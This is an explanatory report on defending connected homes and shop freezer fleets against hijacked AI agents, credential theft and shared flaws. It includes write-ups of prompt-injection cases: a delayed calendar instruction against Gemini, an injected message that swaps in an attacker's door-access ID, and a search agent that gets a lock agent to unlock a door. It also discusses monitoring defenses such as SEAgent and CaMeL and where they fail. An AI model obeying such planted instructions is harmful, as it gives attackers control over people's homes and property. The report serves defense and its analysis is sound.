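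The attack on Gemini got around step-by-step checks by delaying its action until the user's next message. SEAgent clears the agent's working text after each request, which should remove the delayed instruction. If a later request needs something from an earlier one, a memory component brings back the relevant text and restores its place in the graph, so the old calendar entry would still count as outside text. Ji and colleagues did not test this against Gemini itself.

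Tests of earlier defenses used a simulated smart home with an owner and guests. One defense, CaMeL, uses the user's request to fix the order of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. The owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. A hidden instruction in the message substituted the attacker's ID. CaMeL made the right calls in the right order, but with the attacker's ID, which gave the attacker access to the house.

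In another case, the user installed a web search agent whose hidden instructions told it to ask the smart lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the lock agent complied. SEAgent blocked this confused deputy attack because the path to the lock began at an unverified agent. This evidence comes from a single worked case, since Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents.

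### Attack success with and without the rules

For prompt injection, Ji and colleagues used two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, a defense that runs each tool in a separate compartment. The figures are the attackers' success rates:

| Attack | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: physical harm, through a tool's result | 21.8% | 0% | 0% |
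| InjecAgent: physical harm, through a poisoned database | 80.0% | 4.7% or 54.6% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: all attacks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

IsolateGPT has two figures for the poisoned database because the result depended on whether the text reached one compartment or the central planner.

The zeros reported for SEAgent depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people checked them, which is more care than most householders would take. SEAgent also allows any action that matches none of its rules, whereas the heating policy blocks any action it doesn't list. A new garage door tool with the wrong sensitivity label could therefore match no rule and be allowed. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools aren't malicious, so the results don't cover malicious add-ons like those on ClawHub.

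The rules produced only two false alarms in the benchmark of ordinary tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted to prevent them. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would let attackers plant instructions there without triggering SEAgent's rules.

SEAgent monitors the agent, so it doesn't help when a thief sends commands to the hub from another computer. An owner would also need limits enforced by the hub.

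### When should a person have to approve?

A platform can require a person's approval for commands that are useful but too risky to allow outright. After the Stryker attack, CISA recommended requiring a second administrator's approval for mass wipes and for changes to scripts, configurations and administrators' roles. On a platform for shop freezers, the equivalent would be requiring a second person to approve a change to the defrost settings across all branches. CISA also advised limiting each role to the actions, users and devices that its daily work requires.

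An intruder who controls two administrator accounts can make a request with one and approve it with the other. At Stryker, the attackers reportedly used one administrator account to create another, so a platform must require approval to create any account that can approve requests. The two accounts also need separate protection. If an intruder had a 2% chance of stealing each account and the thefts were independent, the chance of stealing both would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But if the same mailbox can reset both passwords, an intruder needs to break into only that mailbox.

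Approval fatigue is harder to prevent. Under the heating policy, an agent can make four changes an hour for 17 hours, so a hub that required approval for every change could send 68 prompts a day. Few people would keep reading them. Christodorescu and colleagues identify a human weak link in two of their 11 case studies of attacks, one on OpenAI's browser agent Operator and one called AI ClickFix. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that attackers already exploit the person as well as the model.

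One careless approval can also have lasting effects. SEAgent can prompt the user instead of refusing, and the user can choose to always allow the pattern. This creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the other rules. The default answer is to refuse.

Approval prompts work better when they are rare. A request to wipe thousands of devices at 5 a.m. would stand out to an administrator who seldom sees a prompt. A platform could let the heating agent make its four changes without asking and require approval only for a fifth.

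The hub should enforce the approval, for the same reason it should enforce the other limits. Home Assistant's guide tells owners that Claude asks for permission before calling any tool. That prompt comes from Claude's software, so someone who uses a copied token elsewhere would never see it.

Requiring a second person can also be impractical. Many households have only one adult, and a refrigeration technician who needs to correct hundreds of freezers at 4 a.m. can't wait for a colleague to wake up.

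### What narrow permissions cost

Ji and colleagues measured how often each system chose the right tools and inputs for ordinary tasks:

| Tools needed | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |

IsolateGPT made the agent much less useful because it wrongly flagged 18.3% of harmless two-tool tasks as attacks. These are the tasks for which people want an agent instead of a single manufacturer's app.

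SEAgent's effect on task scores is less clear. The agent scored higher with SEAgent than without protection in two of the three rows. SEAgent's rules can only block actions, so differences of a few points probably reflect chance. The agent scored lower with SEAgent on two-tool tasks, but wrongly blocked tasks can't explain this because SEAgent raised no false alarms there.

Those figures come from a test with the memory component switched off. In a separate test with it on, SEAgent scored 50.0% on two-tool tasks, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call the overall difference modest, at 68.3% against 73.0%, but the drop on two-tool tasks was much larger. SEAgent needs the memory component to follow outside text from one request to the next, so an owner who wants protection against delayed attacks can't leave it out. A further test with several agents gave better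 results, but the researchers ran it without enforcing the rules, so it provides little evidence of how much the rules reduce performance.

None of these tests measured how often the rules would block legitimate requests at home. An owner might ask an agent to warm the house before the first meeting of the day. The agent would then read calendar text and send a command to the boiler. The calendar attack follows the same path, so SEAgent would refuse the request. The platform could avoid the conflict by giving the agent only the meeting's start time, which has no room for a hidden instruction.

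A read-only agent could still do much of what Google's early testers wanted, but it couldn't turn the heating down.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez rejected Home Assistant's narrower interface because it excluded all administrative work, and they wanted their agent to also repair failed automations and reconnect devices. On 25 such problems, none of the six models they tested scored above 48.6% on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong commands. The best score on ordinary tasks involving several devices was 89.9%. An owner who denied those models administrator access would therefore have given up only repairs that often involved wrong commands. Newer models are probably better at repairs, so owners will be more tempted to give them administrator access.

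## How far can separation and device-level limits contain a compromise?

A hub's permission rules protect the devices only while the hub applies them. Someone who steals an administrator's credential can change the rules, and someone who breaks into the hub can bypass them. To contain either attack, an owner needs separation that doesn't depend on the rules, or devices that reject dangerous commands no matter who sends them.

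### Three networks and one credential

Segmentation means dividing devices, networks and accounts so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Most advice to householders covers only the networks. Suppose the owner of the example home puts the four cameras on one network, the two locks on a second and the boiler on a third, with a firewall that blocks traffic between them. A hacked camera can no longer contact the locks or the boiler.

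But the hub has to contact all three networks, so the firewall lets its commands through. An attacker with the hub's credential can still send orders through the hub to all seven devices, just as before the owner divided the network. If the devices take commands from their makers' clouds, the firewall lets those through too, because they arrive over connections that the devices opened themselves.

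Separate accounts would reduce the number of devices one credential can reach, since the hub could issue three credentials, each valid for one group of devices. Separate control servers go further by using three hubs that share no login. The table counts the devices an attacker could contact or command, assuming each measure works as intended.

| Arrangement | From a hacked camera | With a stolen hub credential | From a hacked hub |
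|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one credential, one hub | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Three networks, one credential, one hub | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Three networks, three credentials, one hub | 4 | At most 4 | 7 |
| Three networks, three credentials, three hubs | 4 | At most 4 | At most 4 |

With three hubs, no single hub can check the locks before turning down the heating. An owner could restore that function by connecting one agent to all three, but the agent would then hold all three credentials, and anyone who took it over could again reach seven devices.

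### Permissions at the broker and in the device

Many device fleets, like DJI's vacuums, communicate through an MQTT broker, which can keep a list of permitted topics for each credential. For an agent that looks after one shop's freezer, the list might allow it to read `shop/3/temperature` and publish to `shop/3/setpoint`. A thief with this credential could change the temperature in shop 3, but the broker would refuse a message to `shop/4/setpoint`.

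The freezer's own credential needs the reverse permissions, to publish temperatures and read setpoints. A thief who extracted it could report false temperatures but could not command anything directly. These limits are lost if an installer saves time by allowing `shop/#`, because the credential then covers every shop.

Each Matter device checks requests against its own access control list. Each entry specifies a controller, the parts of the device it may use and its level of privilege. The main levels let a controller view the device's state, operate it, manage its settings or administer the list. The device refuses any request that no entry allows. If a controller is only on the thermostat's list, an attacker who steals its credential can't use it on a lock.

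Device access control lists do little against a hijacked agent in a typical home, because the agent's commands come through the hub, which is usually an administrator on every device's list. An owner could avoid this by pairing a thermostat, for example, with a second controller that serves only the agent, since Matter lets several controllers share a device.

A proxy can check permissions for older equipment, which often can't do so itself. Shastri, Hanafy and colleagues (2025) built a system for visiting devices, such as a delivery robot that needs to open a garage, in *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration*. The robot receives a signed token that lists the devices and actions it may use, and a small proxy for each device checks the token and limits the rate of requests. The proxies added at most 2 milliseconds of network delay and 0.3 milliseconds for the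 permission check, so speed is no reason to omit them. But the proxies can run on the home hub, and an intruder who controls that hub could probably bypass them.

Shastri and colleagues also describe guest access on the Nest thermostat, Alexa and SmartThings as all or nothing. Cloud services for developers offer much finer rules, but most householders lack the technical knowledge to set them up.

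### A chain of ten shops

A hypothetical chain of ten shops uses an agent at head office to adjust its freezers through a supplier's cloud service. If the agent has one credential for the whole chain, a thief who copies it can thaw the food in all ten shops. Using a separate credential for each shop limits the damage from one stolen credential to a single shop, and the chain can send its technicians there and bring in stock from the other nine.

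The improvement depends on where the chain keeps the new credentials.

| Arrangement | What the attacker takes | Shops exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One credential for the chain | That credential | 10 |
| Ten credentials, stored separately | One shop's credential | 1 |
| Ten credentials in one agent's configuration file | The file | 10 |
| Ten credentials, plus a head-office account that can issue more | The head-office account | 10 |

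The third arrangement is the easiest to set up and gives almost no protection. It also leaves the chain open to prompt injection, because an agent that reads a hostile delivery note can use all ten credentials. Running ten agents with one credential each would limit the damage to one shop, unless the attacker can get the same text to all ten, for example in an email from a supplier to every branch.

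A flaw in the supplier's cloud service could expose all ten shops, however the chain manages its credentials. A separate control server in each shop removes that risk. But the French supermarkets had separate controllers, and attackers still reached about 700 sites in one night because so many of them shared weaknesses.

### Limits built into the equipment

A device-level limit is a restriction built into the equipment that applies regardless of the commands it receives. The French freezers show how such a limit can fail. Innovation Post's *L'attacco ai frigoriferi dei supermercati e i requisiti dell'iper ammortamento* (2026), drawing on reporting by Le Monde, says the attackers raised the defrost target temperature to 50°C and the duration from one hour to eight. Either setting should have stopped the heater, but both could be changed through the control system. They therefore protected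 the food from a stuck heater or a forgetful technician, but not from an intruder.

A fixed timer in the freezer's circuitry would have limited the heating. Suppose the timer lets the heater run for one hour, then keeps it off for at least five, and nobody can change these limits remotely. During an eight-hour attack, the heater could run for at most two hours instead of eight. Without the off period, an intruder could get around the one-hour limit by starting a new defrost as soon as the last one ended.

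The manufacturer of a Matter thermostat sets a maximum target temperature that no controller can change, and the owner can set a lower maximum. A controller with permission only to operate the thermostat can't exceed the owner's maximum. One with permission to manage the thermostat's settings can raise the owner's maximum, but only as far as the manufacturer's.

An interlock physically prevents a dangerous state without relying on software. In a freezer, a heat-sensitive switch wired in series with the defrost heater could cut the current at a fixed temperature. The cabinets that reached 50°C probably had no such switch, or had one meant to prevent a fire rather than save the food. Even with a heater interlock, an attacker could still thaw the food more slowly by switching off the compressor.

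Staff then need to notice in time, even if the intruder falsifies the displayed temperature. Claroty's researchers did this in a test on a Copeland controller, according to IT-Administrator's *Wenn Hacker die Kühlung übernehmen*. A battery-powered thermometer with its own alarm, unconnected to the refrigeration system, would still have shown the true temperature.

A manual override lets someone at the machine cut off remote commands and return the machine to a safe state. With a switch on each cabinet, shop staff could restart the cooling without waiting for a technician. The switch should work without the controller, which an intruder may have disabled. Network Security Magazine's *Six Unpatched Danfoss Refrigeration Controller Flaws Could Allow Remote Takeover Without Login* reports flaws that let an attacker make a controller unusable until someone physically replaces it.

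Fixed limits also block some legitimate work. A technician may need a longer defrost than the limit allows to clear a badly iced coil, and would have to visit the shop to run it. Fixed limits also suit some devices better than others. A manufacturer can rule out heater temperatures that are always dangerous, but whether it is safe to unlock a door depends on who is outside, which the lock cannot detect.

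### Three robots without basic protections

An owner can't assume that a manufacturer has built in any of these limits. In *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), the security company IOActive describes how it worked with Alias Robotics to assess the security of a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a window-cleaning robot. Alias Robotics supplied an AI agent that started with only each product's name and access to the product. With human guidance, the agent found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical.

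All three robots exposed critical functions without requiring a credential. The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth commands to its motors from up to 70 meters away, and an attacker could turn off the window cleaner's suction while it was cleaning. Authorization checks in a hub or cloud service would not stop someone nearby from sending such commands.

The window cleaner also installed new firmware, the software built into a device, without checking who had made it. An attacker who can replace the firmware can remove any limit it contains, which is a good reason to put the most important limits in hardware.

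Weak devices can undermine separation across a fleet, as the lawnmower shows. Every unit contained the same MQTT login. Starting from one lawnmower, the AI agent got into the manufacturer's broker, which still had its default administrator credentials. It found 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could command any of them. Topic permissions would not have stopped the agent, because a broker's administrator can normally change them.

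Three products are too few to estimate a failure rate for consumer robots, and IOActive sells this kind of assessment. But its researchers had found the same types of flaw in more than a dozen robots in 2017, so the problem isn't confined to these three manufacturers.

### Official guidance for industry

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), uses the Purdue model, which divides a plant into levels. The last column of the table applies these levels to a supermarket's refrigeration.

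| Level | What it contains | Supermarket equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and moving parts | Temperature probe, fan, defrost heater |
| 1 | Local controllers | Regulator in each cabinet |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The store's refrigeration manager |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance and performance records |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Head office, and probably the agent |

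According to the guidance, language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the equipment below. Industrial engineers divide the levels into zones, connect the zones through a few controlled links and specify what each link may carry. CISA and its partners prefer links where the equipment pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access inward. They recommend sending data to business networks one way, through a monitored holding area.

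In the ten-shop chain, an agent behind such a link could read every freezer's temperature and recommend a change, but a person would have to make it. A stolen agent credential would then expose no freezers, whether the chain used one credential or ten. But the chain would lose the convenience of having the agent adjust the freezers, which is a large part of why companies want an agent.

The guidance advises operators to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, but doesn't prohibit it. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices, and say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Operators should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. This takes practice, because the agencies expect staff who rely on AI to lose some of their manual skills.

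All of this advice is voluntary for operators of critical infrastructure, and the document gives no data on how well the measures work. The aftermath of the French attack provides some evidence about one of them.

### What French operators did after the attack

CISA's 2025 advisory on the refrigeration controllers, *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series*, had already recommended keeping them off the internet. Few operators seem to have acted on such advice. IPinfo (2026) found between 2,464 and 2,622 exposed Danfoss control pages worldwide in every scan from late March 2026 until the attack. Of the 1,331 it found in France just before the attack, 1,019 had been exposed at the same address six months earlier.

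The scanning company Censys then counted 71% fewer French pages within three days, down from 1,825 on October 11 to 537 on October 14, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Censys concluded that operators were taking their controllers offline, because fully patched and unpatched pages both fell by about 70%, whereas installing updates would have raised the patched share.

IPinfo found a similar result with a different method. Of its 1,331 French pages, 316 were still online at the same address on October 14, a drop of 76%. Pages on controllers with every known fix fell from 195 to 54, and those on older controllers that Danfoss no longer supports fell from 527 to 64.

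Bitsight's *Thousands of Exposed Fuel Gauges Just Left the Internet* points out that such counts can overstate how many devices have gone offline, because internet providers often give customers new addresses. Address changes can't explain much of the French drop, because in a normal week only 3% to 7% of the pages disappeared from their addresses. The number of pages for Copeland's XWEB controllers, which the French authorities had also named, fell by 71% in France but only at the usual rate elsewhere.

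The scans can't show who closed each page. About two-thirds of the French Danfoss pages used one national internet provider, so a block by that provider could have removed many at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reports that Censys later said a wider fall in exposed refrigeration controllers was consistent with action by either providers or owners.

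Disconnecting was also much easier than patching. The oldest controllers no longer receive updates. According to Innovation Post, upgrading the newer model requires installing intermediate versions, can't be reversed and often needs a technician with a USB stick. Danfoss tells customers to check for connections to other companies' systems before upgrading, because the newer software has stricter default security settings.

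An operator who had installed every update in October and stayed online would still have been vulnerable. A researcher at the Dutch consultancy Midnight Blue later took less than an hour of reading the firmware to find the six flaws that Network Security Magazine describes. They affect every version up to 5.3.2, and attackers can exploit them without logging in. On November 24, CISA warned of a critical flaw in the same controllers that also had no fix yet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*.

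Disconnecting a controller blocks new commands, but the controller can keep running a defrost schedule that an intruder has already changed. Network Security Magazine therefore advises checking setpoints, schedules, alarms and user accounts. Malicious code can also survive a factory reset or an update because the controllers don't verify their software when they start.

Many controllers may already have been separate from the shop's network. According to *Une faille de sécurité dans des réfrigérateurs* (2026), contractors often connect them through their own 3G or 4G modems, outside the shop's firewall and out of view of its IT staff. An intruder on the office network could not easily reach such a controller, but anyone on the internet might.

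### Alarms, repairs and temperature records

Shops that disconnect their freezers can lose useful early warnings. Such warnings limited losses at one Paris supermarket in October and prevented them at the French blood service in November. Without a connected controller, a shop may not learn of an ordinary breakdown until staff arrive in the morning.

An operator can keep receiving alarms without accepting commands from outside. The controller can send readings and alerts through a link that carries data only outward, as CISA and its partners recommend for industrial data. It is better to send them from an independent thermometer, because an intruder who had taken over the controller could suppress the controller's alerts but not the thermometer's.

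Temperature records don't require inbound access either. The European rule, which Boursorama's *Des frigos de supermarchés exposés aux cyberattaques* dates to 2005, requires operators to keep frozen-food temperature records for at least a year. Online storage became the usual solution because there was so much data. A recorder in the shop could store the records instead, provided someone backs it up.

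Contracts may be a bigger obstacle. IPinfo reports that CERT-FR, France's government cyber response team, told operators to check their insurance terms before cutting off the data their controllers send to refrigeration contractors. A shop that disconnected in a hurry to keep hackers out might have lost its cover for ordinary breakdowns.

Remote repair is the hardest function to preserve, because the contractor must be able to send commands. CERT-FR recommends a VPN, a private encrypted connection that requires its own login, and treats a firewall that admits only the contractor's addresses as a stopgap. A VPN hides the control page from the rest of the internet. But if the contractor uses one VPN login for all ten shops in the example chain, and the controllers share a password, a thief with both can reach all ten. The contractor would need a separate login for each shop, stored separately.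 A shop could also keep the connection closed until someone on site opens it for a repair, though there may be nobody there at 4 a.m.

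## Is one guarded platform safer than many separate logins?

A chain with a separate login for each of its ten shops has ten logins to protect, as does a household with devices from ten makers. Most people neglect some of their accounts. An owner could instead put all the devices behind one well-protected login, but a thief who got into it would control them all.

### What a central platform can enforce

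A central platform can protect people who would never set up good security themselves. It can require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from an app. Someone with ten separate accounts has to switch this on ten times, if all ten makers offer it. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) found that multifactor login cut the risk of a break-in to commercial accounts by 99.22%, and by 98.56% where the credentials had already leaked. The researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells such logins, but the effect is so large that even considerable bias would leave most of it.

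The platform can also ban dangerous actions for everyone, as Google does with unlocking doors, and fix a flaw in its servers for all customers on the same day. It can record every command in one log. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that an agent's actions are otherwise scattered across the logs of separate tools, with nothing to link them to the user's request.

Separately managed devices also become less secure when makers stop maintaining their apps. For *When Apps Outlive Vendors*, Kang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) collected 61,500 Android apps for connected devices that had left Google's store or gone two years without an update. They found security risks in 73.6%, such as outdated components with known flaws. In one scenario, a maker lets its web address expire, an attacker registers it, and the app then sends the attacker the lock status of the front door. The 73.6% figure is rough, because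 a third of the apps in a sample they checked by hand did not control devices, and attackers can't exploit every known flaw.

A platform solves only part of this problem. An owner who controls an old lamp through a hub such as Google's can delete the maker's abandoned app. But Google can't update another company's lamp, and the lamp may still depend on the maker's cloud.

### What one login exposes

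With single sign-on, one login opens many services. Its main weakness is that a break-in at the sign-on service endangers every system that relies on it, as *KeyAuth* (2012) warned. *KeyAuth* also pointed out that the provider can change its terms or cut a customer off. In a connected home, a suspended account could disable every device even without an attack.

In January 2026, attackers posing as IT staff called employees at several companies. According to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters flip the script on MFA in new data theft attacks* (2026), the callers said the company was updating its multifactor login and sent employees to a fake sign-in page, which captured their passwords and codes. The attackers then registered their own device as the second factor and searched the companies' cloud services for data. Panera Bread and Match Group were among the victims.

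The protection therefore depends on the kind of second factor. In Computer Weekly's *Wave of ShinyHunters vishing attacks spreading fast*, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, recommended passkeys or security keys. These resist this trick because they don't work on a fake site. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign* reported in November that Okta, which sells single sign-on, found that a similar phishing kit could not get past logins that use them.

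No login method protects customers from a flaw in the login service itself. *One Token to rule them all*, by the security researcher dirkjanm, describes such a flaw in Entra ID, which manages logins for Microsoft's business accounts. An old interface failed to check properly which customer a token came from, so a token from the researcher's own test account could have given administrator access to almost any other customer's account. DJI's servers lacked the same kind of check. No Entra ID customer could have blocked the attack by changing a setting, and reading data this way left no log entries. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2025, three days after the researcher reported it, and detected no abuse.

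### Ten device groups

A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose an owner has ten equally valuable groups of devices. With separate logins, a thief has a 2% chance of stealing each one in a given year, and the thefts are independent:

average loss = 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 groups

chance of losing at least one group = 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%

chance of losing all ten = 0.02¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷

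Now suppose one platform controls all ten groups, and better protection halves the chance that its login is compromised, from 2% to 1%. The average loss is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 groups. There is a 1% chance of losing all ten groups at once, and otherwise none are lost.

The platform halves the average loss and makes any theft much less likely, but a total loss, which is practically impossible with separate logins, becomes likely enough that the owner should plan for it. The percentages are invented. The platform has the lower average loss whenever its risk is below 2%. The figure of 1 in 10¹⁷ holds only if the thefts are independent, which they seldom are in practice.

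### Reused passwords and shared stores

A thief who learns one password will try it elsewhere. Radwan and Zejnilovic report in *Password reuse is rampant* that in late 2024, 41% of successful human logins to websites on Cloudflare's free plan used a leaked password. Campus Technology's *Attackers Now Focus on Credential Theft to Access Systems* (2026) gives a newer Cloudflare figure of close to 50%. An older Google study, covered in ITPro's *Google*, found unsafe credentials in only 1.5% of 21 million logins.

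The studies counted different things. Cloudflare counted any password that appeared in its collection of leaks, even if it had leaked from someone else who chose the same one. Google counted only usernames and passwords that had leaked together, and its participants were probably more careful than most people because they had installed a tool that checks passwords. The true rate of dangerous reuse probably lies between the two studies' rates.

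Radwan and Zejnilovic also cite a Forbes study in which people used the same password for four accounts on average. If four of the ten logins share a password and none needs a second factor, stealing any one exposes all four. The chance of losing all four is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, and the average loss rises to 0.43 groups, more than four times the platform's. If all ten share a password, the owner has an 18% chance of losing everything.

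*Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User* (Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2014) argues that using strong, unique passwords becomes impossible as accounts multiply. According to a summary by Middlebury (2014), a US college, the paper concludes that reusing passwords can work for accounts of low importance. In a connected home, owners can easily misjudge which accounts those are, since a login for the lights may also control the shutters.

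Software can remember the passwords instead, but then they are all in one place. An agent that looks after all ten groups has the same problem because it stores all ten logins. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of copying the agent's store each year. The owner then has the same 1% chance of losing all ten groups as with the platform, plus the 2% risk on each login. The average loss is 10 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 0.30 groups. Connecting one agent to ten separate accounts is therefore worse than using the platform on every measure in the model.

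### Shared flaws

Separate logins also fail together if the devices share a flaw. Suppose one maker supplies four of the ten groups, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone exploits a flaw that opens all four. With separate logins, the average loss rises from 0.20 to 0.24 groups, and the chance of losing at least four groups rises from about 1 in 33,000 to 1%. The platform's average loss also rises, from 0.10 to 0.14 groups, because the attacker can enter through the maker's systems without using the platform.

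This is the problem of software monoculture, in which many systems run the same software. The best-known warning about it is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), published when Windows had over 90% of the market for personal computers. *CyberInsecurity* argued that spare machines protect against random faults but not against an attack that works on all of them, and recommended using different kinds of system.

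Schneier, one of the seven authors, later gave more weight to the other side in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He noted that Storm, an aggressive computer worm, had infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. He also noted that diversity takes money and expertise, and that using two or three suppliers adds very little of it. One system locked down by experts could be safer than two run by people with less skill.

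The lesson from Storm doesn't apply well to a cloud platform, because customers share the servers as well as the software. A flaw like the one in Entra ID affects them all, regardless of their own firewalls. Schneier's point about expertise applies better. In the French refrigeration attacks, hundreds of separately run sites had weak passwords and controllers open to the internet, and a competent central operator could have prevented both.

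Devices from different makers may also be less independent than they used to be. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents using 23 models produced 48 programs from one specification, and many of the failures overlapped. The experiment didn't involve device software, but makers that rely on the same few models could ship the same mistake under different brands.

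### When harm grows faster than the number of devices

In the model so far, losing ten groups is ten times as bad as losing one. The actual harm can be much greater, as it was for shops whose freezers all failed at once.

Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of groups lost, so that losing one causes 1 unit of harm and losing ten causes 100. The platform's average harm is then 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit, compared with 0.24 for ten independent logins. To bring its average harm down to 0.24, the platform would have to cut its yearly risk from 1% to about 0.24%. More generally, if harm grows as the number of groups lost raised to a power, separate logins cause less harm on average when that power is above about 1.3.

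| Arrangement | Average groups lost | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing all ten | Average harm, if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent logins | 0.20 | 18% | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 0.24 |
| One platform | 0.10 | 1% | 1% | 1.00 |
| Ten logins, four with the same password | 0.43 | 18% | 1 in 200 billion | 1.45 |
| Ten logins in one agent's store | 0.30 | 19% | 1% | 1.23 |
| Ten logins, four groups with a shared flaw | 0.24 | 19% | 1 in 1.6 trillion | 0.40 |
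| One platform, four groups with a shared flaw | 0.14 | 2% | 1% | 1.16 |

Separate logins keep their advantage in the last column even if the devices share a flaw, but they lose it if the owner reuses a password or gives all ten logins to one agent.

Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of devices breached. A burglar might learn whether a house is empty from the lights, the heating or a camera. If any one of the ten groups of devices is enough to reveal this, only the chance of losing at least one group matters. That chance is 1% with the platform and 18% with separate logins, so the platform is far better in this case.

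The table covers only one owner, so it doesn't show the risk of many owners losing control at once. Suppose the platform's 1% consists of a 0.9% chance that someone steals the owner's login and a 0.1% chance that someone breaks into the company. Out of 100,000 customers, about 900 would have their logins stolen in a typical year, at different times. But there would also be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all 100,000 lose control together, and no repair service could visit that many homes in one night.

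Real break-ins often affect only some of a vendor's customers. Google counted more than 700 organizations that the Salesloft Drift theft might have affected, while Salesloft claimed more than 5,000 customers across all its products, according to Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025).

### Central management with separate credentials

An owner can manage access in one place and still keep the credentials separate. In the chain of ten shops, head office would use a managing account to issue, renew and cancel a separate credential for each shop. It could then enforce expiry dates and spot forgotten logins.

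The result depends mostly on how well head office protects the managing account. Suppose central enforcement cuts the risk to each shop's credential from 2% to 1%:

| Yearly risk to the managing account | Average groups lost | Chance of losing all ten | Average harm, if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 1% | 1.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.1% | 0.21 |

If the managing account's risk of compromise is 1%, the design does worse than the plain platform, because the ten smaller credentials only add ways for an attacker to get in. At 0.1%, the average loss is almost as low as the platform's, and the average harm is slightly lower than with ten independent logins. A risk that low is more plausible for the managing account than for an everyday login, since head office might need it only a few times a year, can protect it with a security key, and never has to give it to an agent.

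The managing account remains a single point of failure, and so does anything else that can issue credentials or expand their permissions, such as the service's signing key or the mailbox that can reset the account's password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes the policy decision point, a central service that decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which intercepts the request and applies the decision. The chain could put an enforcement point in every shop, so that a break-in at one would affect only that shop. But all ten would still rely on the decision service, and an intruder who controlled it could approve a harmful command for every shop, leaving only the limits built into the freezers as protection.

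Storing the ten credentials together creates another single point of failure. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes vaults that keep encrypted tokens apart from the agent's code, so that a hijacked agent can't reveal them. OpenCode, a maker of coding agents, ran a similar service called Console, which held a team's keys for AI models and used them on members' behalf without showing them the keys. On October 16, 2026, an intruder entered an old system that OpenCode was shutting down and may have taken stored keys. The incident affected 1.4% of Console's users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. A vault for device credentials could fail in the same way.

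The way the agent connects to the credentials can also undo the benefit of keeping them separate. *AI Identity* points out that an agent that logs in to an MCP server typically gets access to every tool the server offers, and that an intruder who takes over the server gains the combined permissions of all the tools. If the chain puts its ten credentials behind one MCP server, an intruder who takes over that server gets access to all ten shops.

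A platform can also divide its central systems. Microsoft runs separate clouds for some governments, with their own signing keys, and dirkjanm thought a token from the public cloud probably would not have worked there. A home platform could use a different signing key for each region. This would limit how many homes an intruder could reach with one stolen key, but not how many devices in each home.
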